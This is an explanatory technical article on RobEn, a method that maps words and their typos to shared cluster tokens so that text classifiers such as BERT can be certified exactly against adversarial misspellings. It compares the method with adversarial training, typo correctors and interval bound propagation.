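# Robust encodings that group words with their typos to certify text classifiers

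## How typos change a classifier's answer

A robust encoding is a fixed preprocessing step that protects a text classifier against misspelled input. It replaces each word with a token that stands for a cluster of similarly spelled words and their typos, so many misspelled versions of a sentence become a few encoded ones. Running the classifier on every encoded version determines whether any typo from an agreed set would change the answer. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under the name RobEn.

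A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Spammers misspell words to get past filters while keeping the message readable, and people who want to avoid moderation do the same. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a film review sentence, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", which a classifier labels as positive. Changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" turns the label negative, as does dropping the "o" from "downbeat". In a check of 50 reviews whose typos had fooled a classifier, human readers found the original sentiment intact in 48.

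### From words to subword tokens

A neural network computes with numbers, so a tokenizer first splits the text into units called tokens, and the network looks up a learned list of numbers (a vector) for each. Older classifiers used whole words as tokens. Most misspelled words were not in their vocabularies, so the classifiers replaced each with the same "unknown word" placeholder. This lost the word's meaning, but in the same way for nearly every typo.

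BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapt to classification by further training, splits text into subword tokens. A common word such as "beautiful" has its own token, and the tokenizer assembles rarer strings from shorter pieces. It may have to build the misspelling "beuatiful" from fragments such as "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful", none of which carries what the model learned about "beautiful". The extra fragments also shift the position of every later word.

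*Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this fragmentation on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. With about two typos for every five words, BERT's inputs grew by 29.8% in tokens and its accuracy fell by 20.4% relative to clean text. Accuracy fell by 3.5% for a model that processes text as an image and so has no subword vocabulary. The two models also differ in architecture and training, so tokenization may not explain the whole gap. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes more direct evidence from French. Benamar and colleagues took two French versions of BERT and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for misspelled words and those for their correct forms. Identical vectors score 100%, and the average was 39% for medical text, 27% for emails and 19% for legal text.

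Splitting words into subwords makes a classifier more vulnerable to an attacker who chooses the typos, even though part of each misspelled word survives. Pruthi and colleagues found that a single well-chosen edit per sentence cut the accuracy of BERT, which uses subwords, from 90.3% to 45.8% on film reviews, while a weaker classifier with whole-word tokens fell from 79.2% to 58.6%. They explain that a subword model treats each misspelling of a word such as "beautiful" as a different input, so the attacker can try them all and keep one that works.

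### Typo sensitivity in 2025 and 2026

Language models have grown much larger since BERT, and typos mostly affect the larger ones less. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audits models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Delaunay put typos into 20% of the content words of 450 inputs and counted how often the chosen answer changed. It changed for 16.0% of inputs with a model of 0.8 billion parameters, 13.6% with 3 billion, 8.0% with 4 billion and 6.0% with 9 billion. Size doesn't fully predict the rate, since a model with only 0.42 billion parameters changed 7.8% of its answers and a different 9-billion model changed 10.4%.

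The task matters at least as much. Typos changed 28% of the answers from Delaunay's 0.8-billion-parameter model on a set of sentence pairs where superficial reading leads to mistakes, but only 3% on emergency-room notes, where several symptoms usually point to the same answer. Such redundancy was known to help long before BERT. According to Sperduti and Moreo, a 2007 experiment on sorting documents by topic found little harm even with errors in 40% of the words.

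Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models in 12 languages with simulated keyboard slips. The typos only slightly reduced performance at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a classification task, but did much more damage on mathematical word problems. At one typo per ten words, the average score of Google's Gemma models across all tasks fell by 9.9% for the smallest model and 3.7% for the largest. The losses for Alibaba's Qwen models had no steady trend, at 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% in order of size.

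Other recent results are just as mixed. On French inputs, *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found that heavy keyboard noise lowered the accuracy of six models by 0.89 to 4.02 percentage points, and that larger models lost less. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between size and robustness. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that errors in the individual letters of Korean syllables still lower the accuracy of two very large models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B.

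All of these experiments place typos more or less at random, so they estimate the damage from careless typing rather than from an attacker who chooses each typo. On film reviews, one chosen edit per sentence cut BERT's accuracy by about half, while random typos in two out of five words cut it by a fifth. A small average loss is therefore weak evidence that the worst-case loss is small, and RobEn addresses the worst case.

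### The attack and its size

A guarantee needs an exact list of what the attacker may do. Jones and colleagues let the attacker edit every word of a sentence, but each word at most once. The attacker may insert a lowercase letter, delete a letter, substitute one letter for another or swap two neighbouring letters. The first and last letters of each word must stay as they are. This restriction comes from research on reading, which found that people can still read words with jumbled interiors if the outer letters stay in place. Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" can become "thae mvie wis misreable" but not "th movie as miserable", which drops the last letter of "the" and the first letter of "was".

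The typo set B(w) of a word w contains w and every string the attacker may turn it into. A short count gives the set's size for a word with m interior letters, where m is at least 1 and no two neighbouring letters are the same.

| Edit | Different strings | For "was" (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 |
| Delete an interior letter | m | 1 |
| Substitute an interior letter | 25m | 25 |
| Insert a letter | 25m + 26 | 51 |
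| Swap two interior neighbours | m − 1 | 0 |
| Total | 52m + 26 | 78 |

There are m + 1 gaps between the first and last letters, and any of 26 letters can go in each, which makes 26(m + 1) insertions. Each interior letter creates one duplicate. For example, adding an "a" to "was" before or after the existing "a" gives "waas" either way. Subtracting these m duplicates leaves 25m + 26 insertions. Words with double letters have somewhat smaller typo sets, because deleting either "o" from "good" gives the same string. The typo set of a two-letter word has 27 members: the word itself and 26 insertions.

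The typo set of a sentence x, written B(x), contains every combination of choices for its words, so the sizes multiply. "The" and "was" have one interior letter each and 78 versions. "Movie" has three interior letters and 182 versions, and "miserable" has seven and 390. The product is

78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320

versions of a four-word sentence. Each further word multiplies the total again. For the film reviews in SST-2, Jones and colleagues put the average at about 10^97 versions per review. Allowing edits to at most two words, as Pruthi and colleagues did, gives about 5 million.

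### Four measures of accuracy

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test examples that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every allowed typo. For a sentence x with correct label y, the classifier f scores 1 on standard accuracy if f(x) = y and 0 otherwise. It scores 1 on robust accuracy only if it gives the label y to every sentence in B(x), the set of allowed versions of x, so one misclassified version among 431,842,320 makes the score 0.

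Nobody can run an ordinary classifier on 10^97 versions of a review, so researchers usually settle for one of two substitutes. Attack accuracy is the share of examples still classified correctly after a particular search for harmful typos. The search can overlook a harmful typo but cannot invent one, which makes attack accuracy an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of examples for which someone has a proof that the classifier answers correctly under every allowed typo. The method of proof may fail on an example that is in fact safe, so certified accuracy is a lower bound:

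certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

Attack accuracy can be much higher than robust accuracy. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, studied a film-review classifier that processes text letter by letter. Their attacker could replace up to three letters with neighbours on the keyboard. They trained the classifier on harmful typos and then attacked it with HotFlip, a search that uses the classifier's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with its input) to choose damaging replacements. Attack accuracy was 74.9%, but when they tried every allowed typo, they found that robust accuracy was only 25.8%.

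For about half of the test examples, HotFlip found no harmful typo although one existed. In one such case, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" changed the classifier's label from negative to positive. A failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful typo exists, because another attacker may find one by searching longer or using a different method.

Huang and colleagues could check every version of a sentence because their attack allowed relatively few. With three replacements, the worst sentence had 1,436,026 versions, and with four the check was infeasible. Under the RobEn rules, "the movie was miserable" has 300 times as many versions as that worst sentence. For classifiers without an encoding, Jones and colleagues therefore used a search that edits one word at a time and keeps the five most promising partial results. The search tries very few typos per word; for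 words of more than five letters, it tries only deletions, which produce 7 of the 390 versions of "miserable". The attack accuracy of those classifiers is probably far above their robust accuracy.

### Defences before RobEn

The simplest defence was data augmentation, in which developers add randomly misspelled copies of the training sentences, keep the correct labels and train the classifier on the enlarged set. Jones and colleagues used four such copies of each example for comparison. Four copies include only a tiny sample of the possible misspellings, and the benefit carries over poorly to words that were not misspelled in the training data. Pruthi and colleagues found that their augmented models fitted the training typos well but still failed on attacks against new words.

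Adversarial training is a more intensive version, in which developers repeatedly search for typos that fool the current classifier and add them to the training data. Pruthi and colleagues found that it helped only a little. The form of adversarial training that succeeds in image recognition uses gradients to find the most harmful change to the pixels. That search does not work for BERT, because different typos split a word into different numbers of tokens, leaving no smooth path from one typo to another. Even when adversarial training raises attack accuracy, the result of Huang and colleagues shows that attack accuracy can be a poor guide to robust accuracy.

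Pruthi and colleagues proposed correcting typos before the text reaches the classifier. Their corrector is a small neural network that builds on a 2017 design by Sakaguchi and colleagues. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and how many times each letter appears in between, regardless of order. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation, so swapping interior letters has no effect. Insertions, deletions and substitutions do change the representation. To undo them, the network processes the sentence in both directions and predicts the intended word at each position from the letters and the surrounding words.

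The corrector can output only the roughly 10,000 words in its vocabulary, and it returns "unknown" for everything else. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling these unknown words: passing the original string through unchanged, using a second corrector with a vocabulary of some 78,000 words, or inserting the neutral word "a". The second corrector restored words best, with 6.9% wrong against 10.6% for the neutral word, but the neutral word gave higher classifier accuracy under most attacks.

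They traced this to sensitivity, which they defined as the number of different outputs an attacker can get from the corrector divided by the number of typos tried. For classifiers with letter or subword input, sensitivity was 30.3% when the corrector let unknown strings through, 14.7% with the second corrector and 11.3% with the neutral word. An attacker with fewer distinct outputs to choose from has fewer chances to find a harmful one. However, the neutral word also replaces correctly spelled names that the corrector does not know.

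RobEn adopts the idea of leaving the attacker few distinct outputs. The corrector came with no guarantee. It makes mistakes, and because it uses the surrounding words, a typo in one place can affect the correction in another, so computing robust accuracy would again require checking every combination of typos. Under the RobEn attack, even the weak search described above reduced the average accuracy of BERT with this corrector to 35.3% across six language tasks.

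Interval bound propagation, which researchers first developed for images, can prove that no allowed replacement of letters changes a classifier's answer. It pushes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. To apply it to text, Huang and colleagues took the vectors of all sentences with one replaced letter, stretched the region between them until it also covered sentences with several replacements, and computed the lowest and highest value that each unit of the first layer could take. Each further layer turns the ranges it receives into new ranges. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, and a and b both lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between −1 and 2. The last layer gives every class a lowest and a highest possible score. The answer is certified if the lowest score of the correct class exceeds the highest score of every other class. The test takes about as much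 computation as running the network twice, however many versions the sentence has.

The method does not track how values depend on each other, so its ranges can be too wide. Suppose two units both output the same value, which lies between 0 and 1, and a later unit subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the two outputs as independent and reports a range from −1 to 1. This excess width builds up from layer to layer, until the score ranges of different classes overlap and the proof fails even for safe examples. Huang and colleagues countered this by training the network to keep its worst-case scores good as well as its ordinary ones, and their film-review classifier reached a robust accuracy of 73.1%. Networks trained without this method mostly failed the test.

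The guarantee covered letter replacements but not insertions or deletions, and Huang and colleagues tried it only on networks with few layers. Jones and colleagues explain why it does not extend to BERT. Typos change the number of BERT's tokens, so there is no fixed set of positions over which to compute ranges. BERT's activation functions, which its units apply to their inputs, do not always rise as the input rises, which makes the ranges harder to compute. BERT also has so many layers that any bounds would be too loose to prove anything.

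## Certifying a prediction by checking every encoding

Interval bound propagation is hard to apply to BERT because it must track a whole region of possible inputs through every layer. RobEn instead puts an encoder in front of the unchanged network, which reduces the number of different inputs that can reach it.

### The encoder and the classifier

The encoder, written α, is a fixed function that turns a sentence into a sequence of cluster tokens. The classifier, written g, takes such a sequence and returns a class. For a sentence x, the whole system answers

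f(x) = g(α(x))

The encoder handles each word separately. It looks up a cluster token π(w) for every word w and ignores the neighbouring words, so a sentence with the words x₁ to xₙ becomes

α(x) = [π(x₁), π(x₂), …, π(xₙ)]

Every possible string has a token. A vocabulary word gets the token of its cluster, and a typo gets the token of a cluster containing a word it could have come from. All remaining strings share one "out of vocabulary" token.

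Developers encode the training sentences, keep the labels and train the classifier as usual. They need no misspelled examples or special training objective. Jones and colleagues released an ordinary BERT training script with a few additions, including options to turn on the encoder and to compute exact robust accuracy.

BERT's subword tokenizer is part of g. It may still split a cluster token into pieces, but it always splits the same token the same way, so an attacker can no longer search through hundreds of misspellings for one that breaks into harmful fragments. Although the encoder doesn't use context, Jia (2020) points out in *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* that BERT could in principle use the surrounding tokens to infer which word of a cluster the writer meant.

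### A sentence's encoding set is a product

The encoding set of a word w contains the different cluster tokens that the attacker can produce by editing w:

Bπ(w) = {π(v) : v is in B(w)}

The encoding set of a sentence, Bα(x), likewise contains the different encoded versions of all the sentences in B(x). Because the attacker edits each word independently and the encoder treats each word independently, the sentence's set is the product of the sets for its words:

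Bα(x) = Bπ(x₁) × Bπ(x₂) × … × Bπ(xₙ)

The product contains exactly the encodings of the sentences the attacker can produce. In any such sentence, the i-th word comes from B(xᵢ), so its token is in Bπ(xᵢ), and the encoded sentence is in the product. Conversely, in any sequence of tokens from the product, each token is the encoding of at least one string that the attacker can make from the word at that position. The attacker can combine these strings freely, so together they form a sentence in B(x) with that encoding.

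The number of ways to add typos to a sentence is also a product, of the sizes of its words' typo sets. The number of possible encodings is a product of much smaller numbers, in which a word whose typos all share one token contributes a factor of 1.

### Why the check gives the exact answer

Suppose y is the correct label of x. The system labels every sentence in B(x) as y if and only if the classifier labels every sequence in Bα(x) as y.

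If g predicts y for every sequence in Bα(x), then no allowed typo can cause an error. The encoding α(v) of any allowed version v is in that set, so f(v) = g(α(v)) = y.

If g gives an answer other than y on some sequence z in Bα(x), then z is the encoding of at least one allowed version v, and f(v) = g(z) ≠ y. The attacker can cause this error by typing v, so a failed check is never a false alarm.

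Neither step looks inside g. The classifier may have any number of layers and any activation functions, and Jia notes that the procedure is indifferent to its architecture. The argument does depend on four conditions:

- The classifier is deterministic, so the same tokens always produce the same answer. BERT meets this condition in normal use, because the random switching-off of units (dropout) happens only during training. A language model that samples its answers does not meet it.
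- The classifier receives only the encoding. If it also saw the original text, or even its length in letters, two versions with the same encoding could get different answers.
- Word boundaries stay where they are. An attacker who can add or remove spaces changes the number of words, and the product no longer describes what the attacker can do.
- The check covers the complete typo set of each word. Sampling some of the typos could miss a token.

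The tokens also have to be discrete. Jia contrasts RobEn with work by Garg and colleagues (2018), who compute robust features as continuous numbers, so a small change to the input causes only a small change to the features. That is not enough for an arbitrary classifier, whose output may change a lot in response to a small change in the features. When two misspellings have the same cluster token, the classifier receives identical input and makes the same prediction.

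### The procedure and a worked example

To check a labelled sentence:

1. Split the sentence into words.
2. For each word, list every string in its typo set, look up the cluster tokens and keep the different ones. For each token, also keep one string that produces it.
3. Multiply the numbers of tokens to get the size of the sentence's encoding set. If it exceeds a chosen limit, stop and count the sentence as a failure.
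4. Form every combination of tokens and run the classifier on each.
5. If all the answers match the correct label, the sentence is certified. Otherwise, use the strings from step 2 to write out a misspelled sentence that causes the error.

Suppose that in "the movie was miserable", "was" has two possible tokens and each of the other three words has one. The second token might arise because inserting a "y" turns "was" into "ways", which may belong to a different cluster. These token counts are illustrative; the real ones depend on the clusters.

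| Word | Strings in the typo set | Possible tokens (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| the | 78 | 1 |
| movie | 182 | 1 |
| was | 78 | 2 |
| miserable | 390 | 1 |
| Whole sentence | 431,842,320 (product) | 2 (product) |

Step 2 requires 78 + 182 + 78 + 390 = 728 lookups because it treats the words one at a time. Step 4 runs the classifier twice, instead of once for each of the 431,842,320 misspelled sentences. If "ways" is the only typo of "was" that maps to the second token, one run covers the 5,536,440 versions that contain "ways" and the other covers the remaining 426,305,880.

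If the classifier predicts "negative" for both encodings, no allowed typo can change the prediction for this review to "positive". If it predicts "positive" for the second encoding, the check fails, and "the movie ways miserable" is a sentence it misclassifies. A sentence containing a word with several possible tokens can still be safe, since the classifier may predict the same label whichever token is used.

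Each lookup takes little compute, and the number of lookups grows linearly with the length of the text, but the number of classifier runs can grow exponentially. If every word in a 20-word sentence had two possible tokens, there would be 2^20 = 1,048,576 encodings to check. The method is practical only if most words have exactly one possible token.

### How many encodings real sentences have

Jones and colleagues measured the encoding sets on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. They used two kinds of clusters. A connected-component cluster contains all words linked by shared typos, directly or through other words. Agglomerative clusters are smaller and keep more words apart, but they let some typos change the token. The table gives the share of test examples with only one encoding.

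| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Connected components | Agglomerative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a film review favourable? | 86.9% | 65.6% |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 72.7% | 62.7% |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 71.6% | 50.0% |
| QNLI | Does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | 54.6% | 36.6% |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 45.3% | 35.4% |
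| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 40.4% | 25.2% |
| Average | | 61.9% | 45.9% |

If an example has only one encoding, no allowed typo can change any classifier's answer, so the example is robust if the classifier gets the unmodified text right. With agglomerative clusters, the share of examples with one encoding ranges from about a quarter in RTE to about two thirds in SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. Most of the other examples need only a few runs of the classifier. In both datasets, most examples have fewer than nine encodings.

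Input length probably explains part of the difference between the datasets. SST-2 is the only one of the six whose inputs are single texts rather than pairs, and each additional word makes it more likely that an input has more than one encoding. For example, if 98% of words had only one token, independently of each other, 67% of 20-word inputs would have a single encoding, but only 36% of 50-word inputs would.

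Connected components give every word in the vocabulary exactly one token, but they fall short of 100% because of words outside the vocabulary, which contains the 100,000 most frequent words. Jia explains that a typo of an unknown word may also be a typo of a known one. The unknown word has the "out of vocabulary" token, while its misspelling has the token of the known word's cluster.

A few inputs have too many encodings to check. Jones and colleagues set the limit at 10,000, which an input exceeds if 14 of its words have two possible tokens each (2^14 = 16,384). Only 0.009% of their test examples exceeded the limit, and they assumed that the attacker succeeds on all of these. Their robust accuracy figures are therefore lower bounds, but pooled over all test examples, they are too low by at most 0.009 percentage points.

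### Attackers who may edit only a few words

An attacker who edits every word of a message makes it conspicuous, so it is useful to know how the classifier performs against an attacker who can edit at most b words. The same method gives an exact answer. Jones and colleagues list the encodings that this attacker can produce and run the classifier on each one.

An attacker who can edit at most b words can produce only those encodings in the full set that differ from the encoding of the unmodified sentence in at most b positions. A token changes only if its word is edited, so b edits can't change more than b tokens. One edit per changed token is enough to produce any encoding in the set with b or fewer changed tokens. Edits that leave a token the same count toward the attacker's limit without changing the encoding.

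If the four words of a sentence have 2, 1, 3 and 2 possible tokens, counting each word's original token, the full encoding set has 2 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 12 members.

| Words the attacker may edit | Encodings to check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 + (1 + 0 + 2 + 1) = 5 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 or 4 | 12 |

The check for a limited attacker never takes more runs than the full check, and it may bring a long input under the limit of 10,000.

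Jones and colleagues used agglomerative clusters to compute the average robust accuracy over the six tasks against an attacker who may edit at most b words, for different values of b. By b = 4, accuracy had fallen to the same level as for an attacker who may edit every word. This is consistent with the encoding sets being small, since most examples have only a few words whose tokens can change.

Jones and colleagues also write that earlier certification methods cannot give stronger guarantees against limited attackers, because they treat the edits to different words as independent. That seems too broad, because the region that Huang and colleagues draw around a sentence grows with the number of letters the attacker may replace. Allowing fewer replacements therefore gives them tighter bounds.

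### Checking text that may already contain typos

The experiments start from clean test sentences with known labels. A spam filter in use receives only the incoming text, which an attacker may already have edited. The attack rules imply that the check is still useful in this case, although the RobEn paper does not include this result.

For words made up only of lowercase letters, the typo relation is symmetric, meaning that if v is in B(w), then w is in B(v). This is because every allowed edit has an allowed reverse. Deleting an inserted letter restores the original word, as does reinserting a deleted letter, changing a substituted letter back, or repeating a swap. None of these reverse edits changes the first or last letter.

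The restriction to lowercase letters is necessary because the attacker may delete any interior character but insert only lowercase letters. For example, the attacker can change "don't" to "dont" but cannot put the apostrophe back.

Suppose the filter receives a text r, which an attacker made from an unknown clean text x. Each word of r is in the typo set of the corresponding word of x and, by symmetry, vice versa, so x is in B(r). If the classifier gives the same answer on every encoding in Bα(r), it also gives that answer on x. For example, a certificate for "thae mvie wis misreable" covers "the movie was miserable", because one edit per word turns the first into the second. The typos then haven't changed the answer, but it may still be wrong, because the classifier can misjudge clean text too.

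The certificate for r does not cover all the other misspellings of x. For example, "waas" and "wis" are each one edit away from "was" but two edits away from each other.

The check on r is also stricter than necessary. Inserting a "t" into "waas" gives "waats", which is one substitution away from "wants" and may share its token. A single edit can't turn "was" into "waats", yet a check of "waas" has to include it. Misspelled text may therefore have larger encoding sets than the clean test examples in the table above, and the check may fail more often.

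If the clean text contains only vocabulary words, the check can be limited to the tokens of the vocabulary words that could have turned into each received word. With connected-component clusters, there is only one such token per received word, because vocabulary words that share a possible typo belong to the same cluster. The received text then has the same encoding as the clean text and gets the same prediction, so no further check is needed.

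### Exact checking compared with interval bounds

Huang and colleagues divide verification methods into complete ones, which find the worst case exactly but require a lot of computation, and incomplete ones, which are faster but may fail to certify a safe input. Trying every typo is a complete method, while interval bound propagation is incomplete. RobEn also tries every case, but it first reduces the number of cases enough to make this practical.

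According to *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), which applies the interval method to replaced words, the bounds may be loose in general. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) measured how loose they were for small classifiers trained to read text character by character. The attacker could insert, delete or replace any one character, so they could test every possible edit and compare the result with the interval bounds for the same classifier. On SST-2, one of their classifiers had a robust accuracy of 48.78%, but the interval method certified only 16.06%, missing about two thirds of the examples that were safe. On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the figures were 62.07% and 29.10%.

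The interval method did not save time either. Insertions and deletions change the length of the text, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues had to run the first part of the network on every edited version before they could compute bounds. On SST-2, the interval method took an average of 5.22 seconds per example, compared with 4.23 seconds for checking every edited version directly.

These classifiers had not been trained to give tight interval bounds, and such training makes a large difference. In Jia's experiments with word substitutions in long film reviews, a network trained this way had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an attack accuracy of 75.0%, so its robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. The same kind of network trained with data augmentation had a certified accuracy of 0.3% and an attack accuracy of 35.2%, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere between those figures.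 The interval method thus works well on networks built and trained for it, while the RobEn check is exact for any classifier behind the encoder.

Bounds for transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, are gradually improving. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tested transformers with up to six layers and a compact version of BERT with four. They measured how far a single word's vector can move before their method can no longer prove that the answer stays the same. On some inputs to the six-layer models, the certified distance was up to 3.6 times as large as with the previous best method, which suggests how loose the earlier bounds were. Moving one vector is a much simpler attack than misspelling every word, because the number of tokens stays the same.

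Interval methods have the advantage that the computation they require does not depend on how many versions of the text exist, whereas the number of encodings can grow quickly with length. In the talk *Building Adversarially Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, Jia calls the strengths of the two approaches complementary, since interval certificates scale well to large inputs, while encodings work with any architecture and for many tasks at once.

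RobEn's check is exact for the classifier combined with the encoder, but this combined system cannot distinguish the words within a cluster. The check does not certify the same classifier running on ordinary text.

### One encoder for many tasks

Interval training must be repeated for every new task and network, and Jia found that one pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. A robust encoder needs to be built only once for a given language and set of typos. Its clusters come from a list of words, their frequencies and the rules of the attack. Jones and colleagues used labels only to tune the agglomerative clusters, choosing the balance between keeping typos together and keeping words apart that gave the highest robust accuracy on labelled film reviews from SST-2.

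Jones and colleagues save the finished clusters in a file and use it for all six tasks. They train a separate BERT classifier for each task on encoded text in the usual way. Someone who later replaces BERT with a better model can keep the encoder and train only the new classifier.

Much of the checking work can also be reused, because a sentence's encoding set depends on the sentence, the attack and the encoder, but not on the classifier or the task. One can store the tokens for each word's typos and repeat only the classifier runs for each new classifier.

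The proof does not depend on how the classifier was trained, so the check would also be exact for an existing classifier that has never seen encoded text. Such a classifier would probably be less accurate, because the encoder replaces many words with others from their clusters. Training on encoded text helps the classifier adapt to these replacements, but training cannot recover a distinction that the encoder has removed. Whether one encoder can work well for many tasks therefore depends on which words share a cluster.

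## Building clusters from words that share typos

RobEn puts different words in the same cluster because they have typos in common. Sperduti and Moreo describe RobEn with an example in which "bird" and its misspelling "brid" share a token. But "brid" is also one allowed edit away from "bid", "bred" and "braid". The encoder ignores the surrounding words, so it has to give "brid" the same token whichever word the writer meant.

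### The vocabulary

Jones and colleagues started from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a collection of some 560 million words from 1990 onwards. They took its 100,000 most frequent words, leaving out any that do not also occur in GloVe, a published table of word vectors. Their code takes word frequencies from the corpus and uses GloVe only to filter the list, presumably to remove stray strings, without considering what the words mean.

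The method needs a limited vocabulary. If the encoder had to give every possible string the same token as all of its typos, then all lowercase strings with the same first and last letters would share a token, including "mother", "minor" and "mxqr". This is because inserting and deleting interior letters one at a time can turn any of these strings into any other, and the token would have to stay the same at each step. The encoder could then distinguish at most 26 × 26 = 676 kinds of words. With a vocabulary, the requirement applies only to the typos of listed words, so a chain of words that must share a token ends when no other listed word is close enough to continue it.

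### Why a shared typo forces a choice

Inserting a "u" turns "at" into "aut", and deleting the "n" turns "aunt" into "aut". If "at" and "aunt" have the same token, "aut" can have that token too, and the typo doesn't change the encoding of either word. If they have different tokens, "aut" can share a token with only one of them, and an attacker can change the encoding of the other by typing "aut". Giving "aut" a separate token would let the attacker change the encoding of either word.

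The developer therefore has to give up some fidelity or some stability. Merging the two words prevents the classifier from telling them apart, while keeping them separate leaves at least one of them with two or more tokens in its encoding set.

Connected-component clusters resolve every such conflict by putting the conflicting words in the same cluster. Jones and colleagues find these clusters by drawing a typo graph, in which each vocabulary word is a node and an edge joins any two words that share a typo. They illustrate it with the words "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt". The table gives one shared typo for each edge.

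| Words | Shared typo | Edit to the first word | Edit to the second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| at, aunt | aut | insert "u" | delete "n" |
| at, abet | aet | insert "e" | delete "b" |
| aunt, abet | abnt | change "u" to "b" | change "e" to "n" |
| abet, about | abot | change "e" to "o" | delete "u" |
| about, abrupt | abrut | change "o" to "r" | delete "p" |

No other pair of these words shares a typo. For example, a one-edit typo of "at" has at most three letters, while a one-edit typo of "about" has at least four.

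No single typo could make a reader confuse "at" with "about", but the two must have the same token if every word is to be stable. The string "aet" is a possible typo of both "at" and "abet", and "abot" is a possible typo of both "abet" and "about". "Aunt" and "abrupt" also share typos with words in this group. The five words therefore form a connected component, meaning that one can get from any of them to any other by following edges. With this clustering, "they shouted at her" and "they shouted about her" have the same encoding.

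Only the rare word "abet" links "at" to "about". Without it, the graph would split into two components, one with "at" and "aunt" and the other with "about" and "abrupt". Adding rare words to the vocabulary can therefore put common words in the same component. A real vocabulary would add more links, because it would also contain words such as "ant" and "abut", which are only typos in this small example.

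### Why the components make every listed word stable

If the typo set of a vocabulary word w contains another vocabulary word v, the two words have the same token. A typo set always includes the word itself, so v is in both typo sets and an edge joins the two words.

If v is not in the vocabulary, it gets the token of one of the vocabulary words that could have produced it. All of those words share the typo v with w, so they are in the same component as w. Therefore v has the same token as w whether or not v is in the vocabulary, and the encoding set of w contains exactly one token.

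Connected components keep as many distinctions between words as full stability allows. Splitting one would leave at least one edge between words in different clusters, and the typo they share would make at least one of them unstable. A single cluster for the whole vocabulary would be just as stable, but it would give the classifier almost no information.

Typos never change a word's first or last letter, so two words can share a typo only if they match in both. All words in a cluster are linked by chains of shared typos, so they all have the same first letter and the same last letter. For example, "cat" can share a cluster with "chat" but not with "hat" or "at".

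Comparing all pairs of 100,000 words would take about five billion comparisons, but an index finds the edges faster. A program lists the typo set of each word and files the word under every string in it. Words filed under the same string share a typo, so an edge connects them. An eight-letter word has six interior letters and up to 338 strings in its typo set, so 100,000 such words would produce up to about 34 million entries. The program then starts at one word, follows edges until it finds no new words, records the words it found as a component, and repeats this with the remaining words.

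### How connected English spelling is

The best available evidence of what such components look like comes from a related graph in psychology. *The orthographic similarity structure of English words* (Siew, 2018) builds a graph of 40,468 English words, connecting two words if inserting, deleting or substituting one letter turns one into the other.

| Part of the graph | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
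| Largest component | 11,365 | 28% |
| 4,881 smaller components of 2 to 34 words | 12,615 | 31% |
| Words with no neighbours | 16,488 | 41% |

RobEn's components will differ in size from those in Siew's graph. Siew's edits may change the first and last letters, so her graph joins "cat" to "hat" and "at", which RobEn keeps apart. But the typo graph contains more than twice as many words. It also joins words up to two edits apart, because each is one edit from the shared typo, so "at" and "aunt" have an edge that Siew's graph lacks.

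Siew's results show how chains bring unrelated words together. Within the largest component, the shortest path between two words had 8.78 steps on average and 31 at most. When she allowed only substitutions, the largest component shrank to 2,468 words, because words of different lengths could no longer be neighbours. Word length and letter frequency don't fully explain the clustering. When she generated random lists of 11,365 strings with the same lengths and overall mix of letters as the largest component, on average only about 2,800 of the strings were connected to one another.

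The number of links between words grows quickly as more edits are allowed. In *How Difficult is it to Develop a Perfect Spell-checker?*, Choudhury, Thomas and colleagues built graphs of the 10,000 most frequent English words. Linking words one edit apart gave about 9,000 links, while linking words up to three edits apart gave 700,000. With links between words up to five edits apart, the whole graph was connected. If RobEn's attacker could make two edits to each word instead of one, words up to four edits apart could share a typo. Many words would still be kept separate because their first and last letters are fixed, but the clusters would be much coarser.

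Common words tend to have more neighbours than rare ones. Choudhury and colleagues found that weighting words by frequency more than doubled the average number of neighbours. A likely reason, given by Siew, is that frequent words tend to be short, and short words have more neighbours. Merging therefore affects a larger share of the words in ordinary text than of the entries in a dictionary.

### Strings outside the vocabulary

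A string outside the vocabulary may be a typo of several vocabulary words. Jones and colleagues give it the token of the most frequent of these words, and use the "out of vocabulary" token only if the string is not a typo of any vocabulary word.

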